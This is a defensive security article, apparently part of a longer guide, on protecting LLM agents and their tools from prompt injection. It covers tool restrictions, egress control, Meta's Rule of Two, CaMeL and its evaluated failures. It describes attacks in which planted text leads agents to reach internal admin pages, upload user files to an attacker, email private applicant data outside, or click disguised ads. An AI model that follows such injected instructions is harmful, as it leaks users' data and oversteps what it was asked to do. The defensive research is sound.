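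OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), adds a way to rank the results by the most serious effect an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. By this measure, an agent that drafts a refund for staff to approve is less dangerous than one that pays the refund immediately.

Better system prompts, more resistant models and injection detectors don't count in this test, because it assumes they have already failed.

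### Limits on what the model can request

The strongest control is to take a tool away from the model, as Microsoft did with Semantic Kernel's download function. The application also has to reject calls to any function it hasn't offered, since a hijacked model can write any function's name. Removing a tool also removes a feature, so this suits tools that the agent doesn't need. Developers can also remove single parameters from a tool. If the shop's code takes the customer's number from the login, nothing in the chat can change it.

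OpenAI warns that an update may add a function that changes data to a connection that previously only read it, and recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination. A tool that reads private records and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they can leak the records.

When the model has to choose something, it can pick an identifier the application already has, and code can build the query or address from it. A hijacked model might pick the wrong identifier but couldn't add a new destination. The drawback, as with fixed SQL queries, is that developers have to anticipate every kind of request.

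Some values can't come from a list, so code has to check them. A field limited to whole numbers from 1 to 8 leaves an attacker eight choices, but a field that accepts any text rules out almost nothing. Web addresses are especially hard to check because the same destination can be written in several ways. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend converting an address to a standard form before comparing it with a list of permitted destinations. They also recommend rejecting loopback and private addresses, as well as redirects, because a permitted site can redirect the tool to a forbidden one. These checks give a weaker guarantee than an identifier does, because one missed case reopens the path.

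### Limits on what a request can do

Other controls limit the damage when a harmful request gets through. Some still work after an attacker has taken over the application. The attacker can then skip the checks in the application's code, but not those in a database or firewall on another machine.

Many applications use one powerful account to serve every customer. If the backend instead applies the rights of the customer making the request, an attacker who hijacks the model in their own chat gains no extra access. But a customer is still at risk from text that someone else planted, because the resulting tool calls run with that customer's rights.

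David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a public review, the shop's chatbot could do only what the reviewer is allowed to do. The application must track who wrote each piece of text. The rule also prevents some useful tasks, such as using private records to answer a stranger's email, unless a person approves them.

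Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. OpenAI describes a system in which each task gets a token that records its purpose and limits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works for one resource and soon expires. Longer-lived keys stay in a separate service, outside the text the model reads. A hijacked model can still misuse a credential during the task. A short lifetime also gives little protection if the credential permits too much, as the temporary ones stolen in the AgentCorruption attack did.

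Internal services should require a login even on the loopback address. A fetch tool that reached the shop's administrative page would then be denied access, unless the application attached an administrator's credentials to every request. Requiring logins gives the company more credentials to manage, and it needs another way to let in administrators who lose theirs.

Egress control works the same way whether a connection comes from a misled model, a flaw in a parser or the attacker's own code, as long as the attacker can't change the rules. However, legitimate requests to new destinations fail until someone adds those destinations to the allowlist.

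Egress control has two common gaps. Traffic to a loopback address never leaves the machine, so a firewall elsewhere on the network can't block it. Blocking it requires running the tool in its own container or adding a firewall rule on the machine itself. Stolen data can also go to a permitted destination, as when Claude uploaded a Cowork user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

### Redesigning the ticket shop's fetch tool

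Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend building addresses in code, restricting outgoing connections and requiring a login for administrative pages, but they didn't test a version of TicketOracle with these changes. A full redesign could go as follows:

| Change | What it stops | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The model supplies an event number and chooses "details" or "reviews", and code builds the address | The internal requests in all five attacks, and requests to a cloud metadata service | Text in the number field that alters the address, and redirects |
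| 2. Code checks the number against the shop's list of events and refuses redirects | Altered addresses and redirects to internal pages | Internal requests through other tools or flaws |
| 3. The administrative interface requires a login and no longer deletes anything in response to a GET request | Reading or deleting records through any tool without that login | Port probing, since even a refusal shows that a program is listening |
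| 4. The lookup function runs in its own container, which can contact only the event service | Port probing, tunnels and direct connections to the attacker from that container | Leaks through the chat reply |
| 5. The chat page displays the model's text without running code or loading images | Leaks through image addresses, and scripts in the browser | False statements in the reply |

The first change is enough to stop the attacks in the experiment. A planted review might still mislead the model into trying to open the administrative page, but the tool would give it no way to make that request. The later changes protect the shop if the first one contains a mistake or a developer adds a less carefully designed tool.

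A review could still say that a concert has been cancelled, and the chatbot might repeat it. The redesign doesn't prevent this, because the model has to read the reviews to answer questions about them.

If the shop later adds a tool for looking up orders, that tool will also need the ownership check described earlier.

Some products, such as research assistants, need to be able to open any web page. Their fetch tool can run on a separate machine with no credentials and no connection to the internal network. An attacker could then make it open only public pages, which they could open themselves. But the agent could still leak private information by including it in the address of a page it visits, so the agent shouldn't have access to any.

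### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a quick check. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If an agent takes in untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out, text planted by an attacker can make it read private data and send it away. Devin and Manus had all three capabilities in Rehberger's demonstrations. Meta says an agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval.

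Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A research assistant can read any page and submit forms (A and C) if its browser holds none of the user's saved logins. A travel assistant can search the web and use the customer's private details (A and B) if it asks before booking and does not visit addresses it constructed itself. An internal coding agent can change production systems (B and C) if a filter admits only material from trusted authors.

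The last example is harder to secure than it looks, because internal material such as error logs may contain text from customers. The travel assistant depends on users to approve its actions, and Meta acknowledges that they may confirm a warning blindly.

The rule also works less well when the user is the attacker. The shop chatbot that showed Sumit Shah other people's orders read messages and looked up records, so it could pass as an agent with only A and B. Yet Shah read the private data in its replies. A public chatbot therefore needs ownership checks even if it satisfies the rule.

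### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
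| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Ask for any action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
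| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without reading outside data, and a second reads the data but has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data, and the program calls tools and other models | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer from the results | Influence the first step, such as the choice of search |

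The patterns protect against different attackers. Planning in advance doesn't help against a malicious user, because the plan comes from that user's request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate context minimisation with a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the message into a database search, then removes the message from its context before writing the quote.

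A fixed plan can also be too permissive. Suppose an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still make it find private files and move them to a public drive, so the commands' arguments also need limits.

For agents that answer questions from a database, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the model write code to analyse the results, without reading the results itself. Text planted in the database then can't influence the model. But the agent also can't notice that the results don't answer the question and try another query. Their paper discusses such drawbacks for ten example applications but doesn't measure them.

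### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds checks on data. Suppose an employee of the ticket shop asks an assistant to summarise today's complaints and email the summary to Maria, a colleague:

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that fetches the complaints, summarises them and emails the summary to Maria.
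2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the complaints in a variable. The planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares these labels with the company's policies and allows or blocks the call.

If a complaint contains instructions to email the customer list to a stranger, those instructions can't add that step to the program, because the program was fully written before anything read the complaint. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The planted text can still distort the summary, and it can influence which branch runs if the program has several. If the program had taken Maria's address from a complaint, an attacker could have changed the address, and only a policy could have blocked the email.

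*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If a stranger asks a public chatbot for an internal page, the planning model may write a program that fetches it. CaMeL is therefore much better suited to an employee's assistant than to the ticket shop's public chat, where limits on the tools matter more.

### What CaMeL costs, and where it failed

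*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of usefulness on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. In each task, a coordinating agent delegated work to four specialised agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

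Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL can't add a step when a result is unexpected and can follow only the branches already in its program. The researchers also had to describe each tool's output format so that the planning model could write code to read output it would never see. They didn't turn on any data policies, so the measured loss doesn't include legitimate calls that a policy would have blocked.

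The same study found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents give each other work. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The coordinating agent got the applicants' data from a database agent, had it summarised, and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. Text planted in the database reached the notification agent's planner as part of a trusted instruction. Although each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address as well as messaging Julie.

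Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered scores on the equipment tasks by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

They also ran 949 attack cases on each model with each defence. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

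The test therefore gives little evidence of how much CaMeL adds to the newest models. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks missing from the test, if its interpreter is correct. But the current interpreter can wrongly label a value as trusted when untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any tool runs. It models every path the program could take and tests those paths against rules. A rule might forbid an agent to disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. This avoids running a long task only to block it near the end. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

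CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote programs with branches for the screens it might encounter. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for an agent with ordinary text-based tools. The design kept at most 57% of the leading models' usual performance.

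It also remained vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement could imitate a cookie notice, and an agent following its planned step for closing such notices would click on it and land on the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click might close a notice on one page and delete a file on another.

### Detecting and responding to an attack

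To make attacks traceable, OpenAI recommends logging at least who started the task, which agent ran it, the relevant context, each tool call and its destination, any approvals, and the result.

David C suggests that companies may need to log the model's full input and output. OpenAI is more cautious because these texts can contain private information, and recommends removing sensitive content where possible. The shop could log the ID number of each review the model read instead of the review's text. It would then have to keep old versions of the reviews, since an attacker could edit or delete one afterwards.

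Failed tool calls are a useful early warning of an attack. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their approach, so their first attempts may leave rejected calls in the log. After the redesign, an internal web address in the event-number field would be a clear sign of an attack, because an honest customer's question should never produce one.

Companies can also watch which programs an agent starts. Microsoft published searches for customers of its security software who use the Semantic Kernel framework. One looks for 21 programs, including command shells and download tools, started by a process whose command or folder name mentions the framework. A hotel-finding agent shouldn't need to start a shell, so any match deserves investigation. The same search would be almost useless for a coding agent, which starts shells in normal use.

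The search can miss an attack in which the harmful code stays inside the agent's own process. It also covers only the past 30 days, and a company may have run a vulnerable version before then.

OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs. A token that the agent has passed to another service may still work after the agent stops, and revoking a credential may not stop a task that is already running. A company that finds a break-in should do both, and should clean or rebuild the affected machine before putting new credentials on it, because an attacker who is still on it could steal those too.

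### What official guidance recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. It also lists "excessive agency" and has published a top ten list of risks for agents. These lists help companies decide which risks to examine, but developers need more detail to design a tool.

A post by David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. It also recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The post warns against filters that look for known attack phrases and against products that claim to stop prompt injection. Its advice is organised under the headings of a European standard on AI security, ETSI TS 104 223. It doesn't specify settings, such as which addresses a fetch tool should refuse.

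The central idea of *Zero Trust Architecture*, a framework from the US standards agency NIST that isn't specific to AI, is that a request shouldn't be trusted just because it comes from inside the network. Trusting requests on that basis exposed TicketOracle's administrative interface. NIST also has an initiative on standards for AI agents, and OpenAI says existing frameworks are still being extended to cover these agents.

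In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The announcement is for organisations adopting agents and includes broad risks such as privilege escalation and gaps in accountability.

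All four bodies treat excessive access or misplaced trust as a central problem. Of these documents, David C's post gives the most direct advice for someone designing a tool. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after these safeguards.
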